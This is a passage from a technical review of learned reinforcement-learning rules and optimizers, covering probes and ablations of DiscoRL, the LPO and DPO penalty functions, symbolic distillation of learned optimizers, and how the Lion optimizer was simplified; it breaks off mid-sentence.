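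In the third analysis, Oh and colleagues trained probes on data from ten Atari games to predict how random the agent's policy would later be and whether a large reward was coming. Probes given $y$ and $z$ did better at both tasks than probes given the policy or the value. They conclude that $y$ and $z$ capture new kinds of information about events on moderate timescales.

The forecast of future entropy is the more surprising result. The rule might use a forecast of low entropy as a sign that an important decision is coming, though this is a guess that the probe can't confirm. No standard reinforcement-learning algorithm has a prediction for this purpose.

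The comparison also favors $y$ and $z$ because they are longer. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so its policy and its values are at most 18 numbers each, while $y$ alone has 600. A longer vector may retain more information about the screen even if the learning rule didn't cause it to. One way to check would be to train the same probe on 600 random combinations of the agent's internal activations. If that probe did equally well, the original result would be weak evidence about the learning rule.

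As with LPG, the probes also can't show that the rule uses the information. For example, a rule could set its target to $r + 0.9\,y_1$ and ignore a second prediction, $y_2$, that equals the number of enemies on the screen. A probe would read the number of enemies perfectly, but changing $y_2$ wouldn't affect learning. To find out what the rule uses, researchers have to change its inputs.

### Do present targets depend on later predictions?

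Oh and colleagues did this by perturbing the predictions at later steps of a segment and measuring how much the target at an earlier step changed. The test makes sense because we know what result hand-designed rules give. Suppose we raise a value prediction by 1 at a later step, keep everything else fixed, and use a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows how much the target at the earlier step changes under three rules. The last rule, TD($\lambda$) with $\lambda = 0.8$, mixes targets of many lengths.

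| Steps ahead | Full return, no bootstrapping | One-step bootstrapping | TD($\lambda$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Researchers tested whether DiscoRL bootstraps by perturbing later predictions and measuring how much its targets changed. If a rule uses only the full return, the targets don't change. If it bootstraps, they do, and how far ahead a perturbation can be and still affect them shows how far ahead the rule bootstraps. DiscoRL's targets changed substantially, so it bootstraps from $y$ and $z$, even though the researchers did not specify what these outputs predict.

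The response to the perturbation is good evidence about the finished rule, but weaker evidence that the search favoured bootstrapping. The meta-network reads each segment backwards, so information from later steps can always reach an earlier target, and even a meta-network with random weights would probably respond. Showing that the search favoured bootstrapping would also require evidence that the response is useful.

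An ablation tested whether the rule uses the agent's predictions, which neither the probes nor the gradients could establish. The researchers set the $y$ and $z$ inputs to zero, so that the meta-network could no longer read the predictions, and trained agents on *Ms. Pac-Man*. The agents played worse, so the rule was using the predictions, at least in this game.

It is harder to say how much DiscoRL's rule was using the predictions, because setting an input to zero can do more than remove information. For example, suppose a rule multiplies every update by $1 + y$, where the prediction $y$ stays between 0.9 and 1.1. The prediction makes almost no difference, since the multiplier stays within 5% of 2. But setting $y$ to zero roughly halves every update, which might badly impair learning. Replacing $y$ with its average of 1 would be a fairer test. Researchers could also replace each prediction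 with one from another moment of the same game, so that it keeps its usual size but no longer matches the current situation.

### Removing a part before the search

The *Ms. Pac-Man* test disabled part of a finished rule. Oh and colleagues also changed the discovery process itself. In separate searches, they removed $y$ and $z$, removed the value function, and replaced the Atari games with 57 simple grid worlds. All three searches produced rules that did worse on Atari than the original.

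These two kinds of ablation answer different questions. Disabling a part shows whether one particular rule depends on it. Because that rule developed with the part available, it may fail when the part is disabled, even if a different rule would work well without it.

Repeating the discovery without a value function lets the search compensate for its absence. In principle, the search could have turned $y$ and $z$ into a value function, much as LPG's predictions came to carry information about value. The resulting rule was still worse, which suggests that the hand-designed value function and the discovered predictions do different jobs. This fits the results of the probes. The result also shows that DiscoRL's success depends partly on an idea that people supplied.

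As with the ablations of OPEN, though, repeating the search can't show what the original rule computes. A poor result also doesn't prove that no good rule exists without the missing part, because the search may have needed more time or different settings.

The choice of test games could also explain the grid-world result. The researchers tested both rules on the games used to discover Disco57, which gave that rule an advantage. Disco57 also did well on other benchmarks, so this advantage is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a comparison on games new to both rules would be more informative.

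Such experiments are rare mainly because they take so much compute. Discovering Disco57 took 1,024 cores for 64 hours, or about 65,500 core-hours, so three more searches of the same size would take nearly 200,000. Disabling an input only requires training some new agents. Repeating each search several times, to separate the effect of the missing part from luck, would multiply the core-hours further.

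Compute limits ablations even for much smaller searches. *GREMLIN*, which tried to run DiscoRL's search on random neural environments, used about 616 GPU-hours and 225 million steps of experience. Disco57 needed roughly 34 billion steps, about 150 times as many. GREMLIN's environments involved several design choices, such as how quickly their states change and how to reward the agent, but repeating the search without each one would have taken too much compute. So we don't know which choices mattered.

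GREMLIN adds to the grid-world result, since its rule did worse than Disco103 on five of six tasks designed by people. In the Atari game *Q\*bert*, for example, agents averaged 282 points under GREMLIN's rule and 874 under Disco103. The random environments may have been too narrow, or the meta-training too short, and one run isn't enough to tell which. Results also varied widely between agents. In *Space Invaders*, three agents trained by GREMLIN's rule scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the 150 averaged by agents trained by the random initial rule.

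### Switching off the predictions in Disco103

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) is the most detailed later study of the released weights. Luo trained agents with Disco103 on small games and disabled various parts of the rule. In the simplest game, Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch a ball falling down a grid. Luo scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and perfect play gets 1.

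In one experiment, he switched off the losses for $y$, $z$ and the auxiliary policy prediction, so the agents never learned to make these predictions. He trained 18 agents in each condition.

| Grid | Final score, all losses on | Final score, three losses off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.990 | 0.221 |

Within the training time Luo allowed, the predictions made no difference on the small grid but were nearly indispensable on the larger one. Testing only one grid would have led to the wrong general conclusion, so the *Ms. Pac-Man* result, which comes from a single game, may not generalize.

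The predictions can be a slight disadvantage. Luo also ran a version in which the effect of the agent's actions reversed halfway through training. On the small grid, agents without the three losses recovered a little faster than ordinary agents, with an average score after the change of 0.62 against 0.56. On the larger grid, they hardly recovered at all. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* studies an agent that trains beside a partner that is also learning. It reports that switching off an auxiliary loss made the agent's policy less random, lowering its entropy by 0.228.

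The collapse on the larger grid has two possible explanations. The meta-network may need meaningful predictions to set good targets for the policy. Alternatively, learning to predict may improve the layers that the agent's outputs share, which would help the policy even if the meta-network didn't use $y$ and $z$. Leaving the losses on and hiding the predictions from the meta-network, as Oh and colleagues did in *Ms. Pac-Man*, would help separate these explanations. Luo's experiment can't separate them, and because it removed three losses at once, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

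### What is the rule's memory for?

Luo mainly studied the memory that Disco103 keeps from one update to the next. He reset it to zero after every update and multiplied all the rewards in Catch by a constant, which changes the size of the numbers the rule receives but not which policy is best. In a separate condition, he left the memory alone and froze the running averages the rule uses to track the typical size of its advantages and errors. Each score in the table comes from 12 agents.

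| Reward multiplier | Unaltered rule | Memory reset to zero | Running averages frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.977 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.176 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The memory appears useless at the normal reward size, but when rewards are a thousand times smaller, the rule fails completely without it. The running averages are just as necessary at that size, so the memory alone can't explain how the rule adjusts to small rewards. The two seem to work together, though the table doesn't show how.

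Luo also checked whether the effect comes from the way the agent stores values. The agent doesn't output a value directly. It spreads probability over 601 points from −300 to 300, after compressing the value with

$$h(x) = \text{sgn}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\right) + 0.001\,x$$

A value of 1,000 becomes about 31.6, well within the range. A value of 1 becomes about 0.415, which the target represents with a probability of 0.585 on the point 0 and 0.415 on the point 1. When Luo removed the compression or narrowed the range, the memory remained essential for small rewards. The difference between the unaltered rule and the rule without memory was between 0.82 and 0.96 in all three versions.

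The memory also matters at the normal reward size in some other games. In a longer version of Catch, resetting it lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.34. In a simplified version of the Atari game *Freeway*, agents without the memory earned almost no reward, but in a simplified *Breakout* they did as well as ordinary agents.

In the most convincing experiment, Luo replaced the rule's memory instead of erasing it. He trained donor agents on Catch for 400 updates, with rewards multiplied by either 0.001 or 1,000. He then copied the donor's memory into the rule as it began to train a new agent with rewards multiplied by 0.001. In some runs he restored the donor's memory after every update, and in others he let it change normally.

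| Memory at the start | Restored after every update | Free to change |
|---|---|---|
| From a donor with the same reward size | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| From a donor with rewards a million times larger | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Random numbers | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The donors' training differed in reward size, so the memory must contain something related to reward size, and the rule must use it. A memory from the wrong donor did much less harm when it could change, so the rule can evidently correct a bad memory at least some of the time.

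This experiment also shows how much the result of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing part. The score was 0.004 when the memory was fixed at zeros, but 0.44 when it was fixed at random numbers. Someone who tried only zeros would overstate the damage from losing the information. The comparison is approximate because the two scores come from separate batches of agents, and the unaltered rule scored 0.83 in one and 0.68 in the other.

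Luo then looked for the reward size inside the memory. At the end of training on Catch, differences between reward sizes accounted for at least 97% of the variation in the memory, and two directions contained nearly all of the variation, so almost any probe could have read the reward size from it. But when he intervened on individual directions, none of the eight comparisons showed a clear effect on learning. With only 12 test agents per comparison, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The memory as a whole matters, but nobody has found which part of it the rule uses.

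This memory made little difference when the task changed. When Luo froze it 500 updates before the agent's actions were reversed, agents on the small grid recovered to 0.93, compared with 0.97 with a normal memory, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents' own parameters were still changing, which was apparently enough for them to recover.

### Small games and an unwritten algorithm

Luo's findings come from games far simpler than those used to discover Disco103. He also trained 30 agents on the full Atari version of *Pong*, but none learned to play within a million steps, so he could not test the memory there. Disco103's meta-training used lifetimes of 20 million steps or more, so its memory may have other functions that appear only in long runs.

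Implementation details also affected the results. Luo rewrote the rule in a different programming framework and confirmed that both versions gave nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. But he also found that shifting one index in the value target formula by a single time step changed how Disco103 compared with A2C, a hand-designed algorithm. On a large Catch grid, agents trained with Disco103 trailed A2C by 0.39 with one choice of index and by 0.02 with the other. An ablation effect smaller than that difference could easily come from the implementation instead of the rule.

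No one has yet written down what DiscoRL computes. With PPO, you can tell from an action's advantage and probability ratio whether the objective will raise, lower or not change the action's probability. Finding Disco103's target for an action requires running the entire 754,778-weight meta-network on the whole segment of experience, starting from its memory state at the time.

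## Can a neural rule be rewritten as a short formula?

Nobody has rewritten DiscoRL as a short formula, but Lu and colleagues did this in 2022 for LPO, a far smaller rule. They meta-trained a network with about 1,150 weights, plotted its behaviour, and wrote a two-line formula that trained agents about as well as the network did. This is the clearest success of its kind. The way they set up the search made this much easier, because it left only one function of two variables to explain.

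### A penalty on changing the policy

LPO is an example of mirror learning, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms that Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster defined in *Mirror Learning* (2022). In simplified form, each update picks the new policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho A - f(\rho, A)\right]$$

As in PPO, $\rho$ is the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, and $A$ is the action's advantage. The drift function $f$ is a penalty for moving away from the old policy. It has to meet three conditions:

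- It is never negative.
- It is zero when the policy doesn't change, that is, at $\rho = 1$.
- Its slope with respect to $\rho$ is also zero at $\rho = 1$.

If the policy stays the same, the objective is zero, because a policy has no average advantage over itself and the penalty is zero. The best new policy must therefore score at least zero. Since the penalty can't be negative, the new policy's average advantage must also be at least zero, so the agent doesn't get worse.

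The slope condition stops the penalty from blocking small improvements. The penalty $2|\rho - 1|$ meets the other two conditions but not this one. Making an action with an advantage of 1 slightly more likely would add a penalty twice as large as the gain, so the agent would never make that change.

When all three conditions hold, the return never falls from one update to the next and eventually reaches the best possible value. This guarantee applies to an idealized algorithm that uses exact advantages and finds the exact maximum, whereas real agents estimate the advantages from samples and take a few gradient steps.

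PPO fits this template. Its clipped objective is the same as $\rho A$ minus the penalty

$$f_{\text{PPO}} = \max\left(0,\ \left(\rho - \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\right)A\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 1, the penalty is $(1.5 - 1.2) \times 1 = 0.3$. The objective is then $1.5 - 0.3 = 1.2$, the same as at a ratio of 1.2, so the agent gains nothing by raising the ratio above 1.2.

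### Learning the penalty and plotting it

Lu and colleagues replaced this penalty with a network that has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its eight inputs are $1-\rho$, $\log\rho$, their squares, and the same four terms multiplied by $A$. Every input is zero at $\rho = 1$ and the network has no bias terms, so its output is zero there too. A final step subtracts one millionth and sets negative results to zero. This satisfies the other two conditions, so the guarantee holds for any weights the search finds.

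They also added PPO's penalty to the network's output, so the search began close to PPO. If PPO's penalty had been the best possible, the network could have learned to output zero, but it learned something quite different.

Meta-training took two days on four GPUs and used only Ant, the simulated walking robot. Networks meta-trained on other robots had similar features, so these features probably aren't accidents of one run. A network that didn't start from PPO's penalty learned during meta-training to clip, as PPO does, but only for actions with negative advantages. It performed much worse than LPO.

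A rule with two inputs and no memory can be shown in a single plot. Lu and colleagues computed the slope of the objective with respect to the ratio for each combination of ratio and advantage, and drew the slopes as a heat map. Training raises the action's probability where the slope is positive and lowers it where the slope is negative. They compared the map with one for PPO, whose slope is zero wherever the clip applies.

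LPO's map differed from PPO's in two main regions. One contains bad actions that have already become less likely. There, PPO stops lowering an action's probability once the ratio falls below 0.8, while LPO raises it again. This keeps the ratio close to 0.8 and lets the agent still try the action occasionally. Lu and colleagues call this rollback, a name from earlier work on PPO.

The other region contains good actions that have already become more likely. PPO stops raising their probability at a ratio of 1.2. LPO keeps raising it, but gradually more weakly, and eventually stops for actions with extremely large advantages, which may be errors in the agent's value estimates. Lu and colleagues call this feature cautious optimism.

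The map also had narrow spikes near $\rho = 1$. Adding them to the formula didn't improve it, so the researchers suspect that the spikes come from the form of the network and serve no purpose.

### The formula for DPO

Lu and colleagues then wrote a penalty with the two main features and called the result Discovered Policy Optimisation, or DPO. (Direct preference optimization, a method for training language models, has the same initials but is unrelated.) The penalty is

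$$f_{\text{DPO}} = \begin{cases} \max\left(0,\ (\rho-1)A - \alpha\tanh\dfrac{(\rho-1)A}{\alpha}\right) & A \ge 0 \\[2ex] \max\left(0,\ A\log\rho - \beta\tanh\dfrac{A\log\rho}{\beta}\right) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. For small $x$, $\tanh x$ is almost equal to $x$, so the two terms nearly cancel and the penalty starts out flat. Further out, $\tanh$ levels off and the penalty grows. The formula meets all three conditions.

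At a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 1, DPO's penalty is $0.5 - 2\tanh(0.25) \approx 0.010$, about a thirtieth of PPO's. The table gives the penalties for some other cases, along with the push, which is the slope of the whole objective.

| Ratio $\rho$ | Advantage $A$ | PPO penalty | DPO penalty | PPO push | DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.42 |
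| 3 | 3 | 5.40 | 4.01 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | −1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.34 |

The advantages are scaled so that 1 is one standard deviation. At a ratio of 3, an action with an advantage of 3 gets a weaker push than one with an advantage of 1, which shows the caution about extreme values. The last row shows rollback, where DPO pushes the probability of a bad action back up after it has halved.

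DPO only approximates LPO. DPO's gradient changes sign at a ratio of about 0.56 when the advantage is −1 and about 0.76 when it is −3. Lu and colleagues put this boundary at roughly 0.8 for LPO.

They compared PPO, LPO and DPO on eight tasks in Brax, the physics simulator they had used for meta-training, with ten runs of each. The tasks included a humanoid, a robot arm and several walking robots, and LPO had been meta-trained only on Ant. LPO and DPO both beat PPO on most tasks, and DPO did as well as LPO. Both also did better than PPO on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In both comparisons, all three used settings tuned for PPO.

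The formula reproduced another effect. On Ant, agents trained by LPO kept choosing their actions more randomly than agents trained by PPO, and so did agents trained by DPO. We should expect this if rollback and cautious optimism are responsible, because both spread probability over more actions.

Lu and colleagues warn that LPO may have adapted to details of Brax's version of PPO, which its developers had optimized for speed. The MinAtar results make this less of a worry but don't rule it out.

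Adding even one input makes a short formula harder to write. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the network receives LPO's eight inputs and a second copy of them multiplied by the fraction of training completed. The resulting rule shifted its limits from bad actions to good ones during training, so no single setting of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could describe it. A formula would need time as a third variable, and a person would have to study a series of heat maps to write it.

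### Searching for the formula automatically

Lu and colleagues found their formula by looking at a picture, which is impossible for a rule with twenty inputs. Symbolic distillation gives the job to a computer. It has three steps:

1. Choose many inputs, either from real training runs or at random.
2. Run the neural rule on each input and record its output.
3. Search for a formula that gives nearly the same outputs.

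The search usually works by evolution. The computer stores each formula as a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. For $\rho A - 0.3$, the tree has a minus sign at the top, with the product $\rho A$ on one branch and 0.3 on the other. The search changes parts of some trees, swaps branches between others, and keeps the formulas that fit best. Testing a formula takes little compute because it doesn't require training a learner.

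Researchers often measure how well the formula fits the rule with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the rule's outputs that the formula accounts for. A formula that reproduces the outputs exactly scores 1, and one that always gives the average output scores 0.

In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied this method to learned optimizers. A recurrent optimizer's memory is hard to put in a formula, so they let the formula use the last 20 gradients instead. They first checked the method on optimizers with known formulas, using gradients from training an image-recognition network.

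The search recovered gradient descent exactly. For momentum with a coefficient of 0.6, the correct weights on the most recent gradients are 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13. The search found 1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.22 and 0.12, plus an incorrect nonlinear term, with an $R^2$ of 0.97. For Adam, the $R^2$ was 0.89. The search found the right overall form, a weighted sum of gradients divided by the square root of a weighted sum of squares, but added unnecessary terms.

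Another of their checks, on an invented rule, shows how a formula can fit well and still be wrong. The invented rule was

$$g_t^2 + g_{t-1} + 2g_{t-2} + e^{g_{t-4}}$$

and the search returned

$$0.997\,g_t^2 + 2\tanh(0.47\,g_{t-1} + g_{t-2} - 0.101\,g_{t-9}) + 1.0007 + g_{t-4}$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The exponential has gone, and the formula contains a $\tanh$ and a gradient from nine steps earlier that don't belong. For small gradients this hardly matters, since $e^{0.1}$ is 1.105 and $1 + 0.1$ is 1.1. But for a gradient of 2, the exponential is 7.4 and its replacement is 3. Presumably most of the gradients in the data were small. Anyone who took the formula as an explanation would badly misjudge the rule's response to large gradients, which is often when training goes wrong.

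### A formula for a recurrent optimizer

Zheng and colleagues then distilled an optimizer of the kind that Andrychowicz and colleagues built in 2016, after meta-training it on small digit-recognition networks. One of the formulas was

$$\Delta\theta_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\text{arcsinh}(t)}\left(\text{erfc}\left(\sinh(g_t) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(g_{t-i})\right) - 1\right)$$

The sum in the formula is a weighted average of past gradients, much like momentum, with $\tanh$ limiting the influence of each gradient. The function $\text{erfc}(x) - 1$ falls smoothly from 1 to −1 as $x$ grows, so it moves the parameter downhill and caps the update. The factor in front is a schedule for the step size. Once $t$ is large, doubling $t$ cuts the largest possible step to about 56% of its former size.

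Zheng and colleagues note that all of these are accepted practice in deep learning. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already found similar mechanisms in other learned optimizers, and finding them again by a different method gives some support to both analyses. The schedule is harder to interpret. The optimizer received only gradients, with no step count, so it may have tracked time in its memory, as the optimizers with warm-ups and decays did, or $t$ may stand in for something else that changes steadily during training.

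They also tested the formulas in place of the original optimizers on a larger network than the one used in meta-training. Replacing an optimizer whose only input was the gradient raised the final loss from 0.19 to 0.33. For four optimizers that received running averages like Adam's, the loss rose by only 0.01 or 0.02, less than the variation between runs.

A likely reason is that running averages already contain much of the history. Judging by the weights in its formula, the gradient-only optimizer used gradients that were 27 steps old on average, compared with less than 6 steps for the others. When a rule depends on older gradients, a formula with a short window leaves out more of its inputs.

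The formula for the best of these optimizers had an $R^2$ of 0.88. It limits each input with $\tanh$, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results over recent steps. Zheng and colleagues then meta-trained the formula's weights directly on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with 23.5 million parameters, which would have taken far more memory with the original optimizer. The formula reached 95.40% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, compared with 95.31% for the best of twelve settings of gradient descent with momentum.

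This result is useful, but it is weak evidence about the neural optimizer because the weights that performed well had been trained further after they were fitted to its outputs.

### A comparison across five rules

Goldie and colleagues ran the broadest test of symbolic distillation in their 2025 study. They used five rules: LPO, LPG, OPEN with and without a recurrent memory, and the simpler optimizer No Features. They meta-trained LPO and the two optimizers without memory twice, once on Ant and once on four MinAtar games. LPG was meta-trained in grid worlds, and they reused a recurrent OPEN optimizer from their earlier work.

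They made new versions of each rule in three ways. They trained another network to imitate it, either of the same size or with layers half as wide. They fitted a formula with PySR, a standard program for symbolic regression. They also had o3-mini propose code, starting from PPO for LPO and from gradient descent or Adam for the optimizers. For most rules, they tested the new versions on the four MinAtar games, four Brax robots, a pole-balancing task and a simplified version of *Minecraft*, with 16 runs each. They tested LPG's new versions only on MinAtar.

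| Rule | Imitated by a network | Fitted with a formula | Proposed by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | Similar to the original | Similar to the original | Worse on familiar tasks, best on new ones |
| No Features | Smaller copies sometimes worse | Poor | Best on both |
| OPEN, no memory | Small gain on new tasks in one case | Failed | Failed |
| LPG | Higher average, less certain | No attempt | No attempt |
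| OPEN, recurrent | Poor | No attempt | Better on new tasks |

They did not try to fit formulas to the two recurrent rules because a 20-step window like Zheng and colleagues' would have required a search over about 380 variables. They recommend training a network of the same size to imitate a rule as a way to improve it with little computation, but the result is another black box and is no easier to interpret.

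Fitting a formula worked only for LPO, the rule with two basic inputs. The formula did not reliably improve performance, which is evidence against Chen and colleagues' suggestion that symbolic rules should generalize better.

### Formulas that explain little

The formula for OPEN on Ant had 20 inputs to choose from and used two of them. After some algebra, it comes to

$$-0.00041 - 0.00014\,c\,z$$

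where $z$ is random noise and $c$ depends on the size of one average of past gradients but always lies between 0.76 and 1. The formula never uses the direction of the gradient, so it can't tell whether a parameter should rise or fall. Goldie and colleagues found that the search tended to settle on such nearly constant formulas. This is understandable, because a constant equal to the rule's average output is the easiest way to reduce the error when the search can't find anything better.

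The formula for No Features on MinAtar is more complicated, but it simplifies too. For small outputs it is approximately

$$0.00037 \times \max\left(0,\ 4.07 + 0.54\,g + m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4\right)$$

where $m_1$ to $m_4$ are averages of past gradients over different timescales. This is a sensible momentum rule with a large constant added. The constant dominates unless the gradients are large, and the result is never negative. Unless a later step changes the sign, the optimizer can push parameters in only one direction. On new tasks it produced invalid numbers.

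LPO's formulas worked, but they aren't easy to read. Here is the one for Ant, with the constants rounded and $\ell = \log\rho$:

$$\frac{-\left(\tanh(\tanh^2 \ell) + (0.99\,\ell)^2\right)}{\min\left(\tanh\left(|A|\tanh(-0.19)\right),\ \dfrac{\min(A - 0.50,\ \rho - 1,\ -0.53)}{|(-0.80)^2| \,/\, |0.50|}\right)}$$

Some of this formula can be simplified, since $|(-0.80)^2|/|0.50|$ is 1.28 and $\tanh(-0.19)$ is about −0.19. The fraction's numerator is never positive and its denominator is always negative, so the penalty can't be negative. The penalty is also zero and flat at $\rho = 1$, so it meets all three conditions for a drift function.

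For advantages between 0 and about 2.3 and ratios above 0.47, the denominator is always −0.41, so the penalty doesn't depend on the advantage. At a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 1, the penalty is about 0.74, compared with 0.3 for PPO and 0.01 for DPO. As printed, the formula would already push the action's probability back down at that point, while DPO would still push it up.

The two formulas describe networks from separate meta-training runs, so they needn't match. But each performed about as well as the network it replaced, so we can't tell from good performance alone which features of a formula matter. Nothing in the fitted version stands out as a principle like rollback, and it would be hard to tell which of its constants are important.

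The theorem behind mirror learning doesn't cover the formula for LPO on MinAtar, because with an advantage of 1, the formula's slope just above $\rho = 1$ is about 0.57 instead of the required zero. The original network met this condition by design. A formula can fit the network's outputs closely and still violate the condition unless the search enforces it.

The formulas are hard to read partly because Goldie and colleagues chose the most accurate ones. PySR can balance accuracy against simplicity, but they found that the most accurate formulas trained better agents. Lu and colleagues instead favored simplicity, leaving out the spikes and keeping only the features they could name.

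### Code from a language model

Goldie and colleagues rated o3-mini's code more interpretable than the fitted formulas, partly because the model explains its proposals in plain language.

Its best penalty for Ant is certainly easier to understand than the fitted formula. For a good action, the penalty is zero until $\log\rho$ exceeds $\epsilon$, and after that it is

$$|A|\,(\log\rho - \epsilon)^2$$

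with a mirror image for bad actions. At a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of 1, this gives 0.04. Like LPO, it weakens the push on good actions gradually, and it pushes bad actions back up once they have become much less likely. It was the model's second proposal, after the first failed to run, and nothing that the model suggested later beat it. In the search it scored 0.975, against 0.970 for PPO.

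Goldie and colleagues noticed that heat maps of o3-mini's penalties often resembled those of the learned networks. The resemblance could mean that both searches found something generally useful, but o3-mini may have reproduced rollback from its training data, since the idea was already in the published literature on PPO.

The model's explanations can leave out important facts. Its penalty for MinAtar multiplies the advantage by a quantity that is never negative, then sets negative results to zero. The penalty is therefore zero for every action with a negative advantage, and nothing limits how far an update can reduce such an action's probability. The comments in the code mention that the penalty can't be negative but not this consequence. A reader can still work it out from the formula in a minute, which they couldn't do with a neural network.

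Code of this kind replaces a black-box rule without explaining it. The language model never saw LPO's network or its outputs, so its proposals can't explain why LPO works. Goldie and colleagues recommend language models over symbolic distillation whenever there is a good known algorithm to start from. That is reasonable advice if the goal is to get a readable rule rather than to understand an existing one.

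### Rules that use only local information

Neuroscientists have long written learning rules as short formulas. In a local learning rule, the change to a connection between two neurons depends only on information available nearby, such as the neurons' activity and the connection's strength. The best-known local rule is Hebb's, which strengthens a connection in proportion to the product of the two neurons' activities. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients, isn't local because it passes error signals back through the whole network.

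One way to get a formula is to build it into the search. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, listed the simple products of up to four nearby quantities and used meta-training to choose a coefficient for each. Every layer then follows the gradient of its own weighted sum of these products. They tested this on a small three-layer network that had to recognize digits from a single row of pixels. The first layer could use information only from itself and the next layer.

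The rule reached 67% accuracy on digits not used in meta-training, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% for backpropagation with the first layer frozen. The largest terms in the last layer's formula are easy to recognize as the usual classification loss and the network's raw score for the correct answer. The first layer's formula is longer and harder to explain, because many simple terms act at once. Perin and colleagues printed six of its largest terms and could describe most of them only loosely, for example as encouraging strong outputs or limiting the weights.

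Cheng, Lansdell and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Supervised Learning by Meta-learning Unsupervised Local Rules*, seemed to find a very simple formula for a neural rule. Their meta-network takes the activity $v_i$ of the sending neuron, the activity $v_j$ of the receiving neuron, and the weight $w_{ij}$ between them, and outputs a change to that weight. For each training image, the learner updates its weights layer by layer with this rule, then updates them again with backpropagation, which also trains the meta-network.

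They trained 100 pairs of learners and meta-networks to classify pictures of clothing. The typical learner became more accurate than with backpropagation alone. They then averaged the outputs of the 100 trained meta-networks and plotted the result against each input. A straight line in one variable explained almost all the variance:

$$\Delta w_{ij} \approx 2\,v_j$$

Under this formula, neurons that are already very active get stronger incoming connections and become even more active. This was surprising because the rules that neuroscientists have proposed depend on the product of $v_i$ and $v_j$.

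Cheng and colleagues then replaced the meta-networks with the formula, which made the learners perform worse than they did without it. They offer three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the researchers examined the meta-networks too late. The meta-networks may have learned a useful rule early and replaced it once the learners had stopped improving. The late rule might only protect weights that were already good, in which case applying it from the start would do harm.

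Another possibility is that the average doesn't represent the individual meta-networks. For example, if half of them compute $2v_j + 3v_i$ and the other half compute $2v_j - 3v_i$, the average is exactly $2v_j$, a rule that none of them uses. Fitting a formula to each meta-network separately would have tested this.

Finally, the best rule may keep changing throughout training, in which case no fixed formula could replace it. Cheng and colleagues suggest adding time as a fourth variable and looking for a moment when the meta-network is useful and the learner is still improving.

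Another possibility is that the small part of the output that the line missed was the useful part. A rule might, for example, change a weight at each step by 2 in a random direction and by 0.1 in a direction that is always right for that weight. The random part accounts for more than 99% of the variance, but after 1,000 steps the random changes mostly cancel and typically add up to about 63, while the small ones add up to 100.

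## Does a rule found as code explain itself?

When Cheng and colleagues replaced their meta-networks with a fitted formula, they lost whatever had made the networks useful. A search over programs avoids that risk, because the program it returns is the rule itself, and anyone can read it line by line. But reading a rule shows only what it computes. To know why it works, we also need to know which lines matter, what problem they solve and where they should fail. Lion is the best example of this difference, because its discoverers could read it at once, but other researchers explained part of it eight months later.

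### From 21 statements to six

Chen and colleagues' search could combine more than 40 mathematical functions in any order, including some with no obvious place in an optimizer, such as arcsin and cosh. Each run took about three days on 100 of Google's AI chips and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Only about a tenth of them had to be tested by training a model, because the software detected when a new program computed the same thing as an old one.

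By the end of a run, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output. The researchers allowed this on purpose because each mutation changes a single statement. An improvement that needs three new lines therefore has to pass through versions in which the first two do nothing yet.

The raw program that became Lion had 21 statements. Software traced which statements the outputs depended on and removed the others, leaving 12. One of the removed statements set the learning rate to the tangent of a constant after the program had used the learning rate for the last time. People then simplified the program further by hand.

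Three of the 12 lines squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result. For −0.003, this gives 0.000009, then 0.003, then −1, so the three lines compute the sign. Another line stored a cosh in a variable that the next step overwrote. Two more lines clipped the gradient and took its arcsin. These did affect the output, but the researchers removed them after seeing no loss of quality without them.

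The last simplification concerned the program's memory, $v$. With $g$ for the gradient and $u$ for a temporary value, the program computed

$$u = 0.9\,v + 0.1\,g, \qquad v' = 1.109\,u - 0.109\,g$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $v' \approx 0.998\,v + 0.002\,g$, which is an ordinary running average. Chen and colleagues described the constants as roughly 0.9 and 1.1, whose product is 0.99, and 0.99 became Lion's default. An average with a coefficient of 0.99 has a memory of about 100 steps, while the original constants give more than 500. The Lion that people use is therefore a tidied variant of the program the search found, and the published results are for that variant.

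### What each line does

In the notation used for momentum and Adam, Lion is

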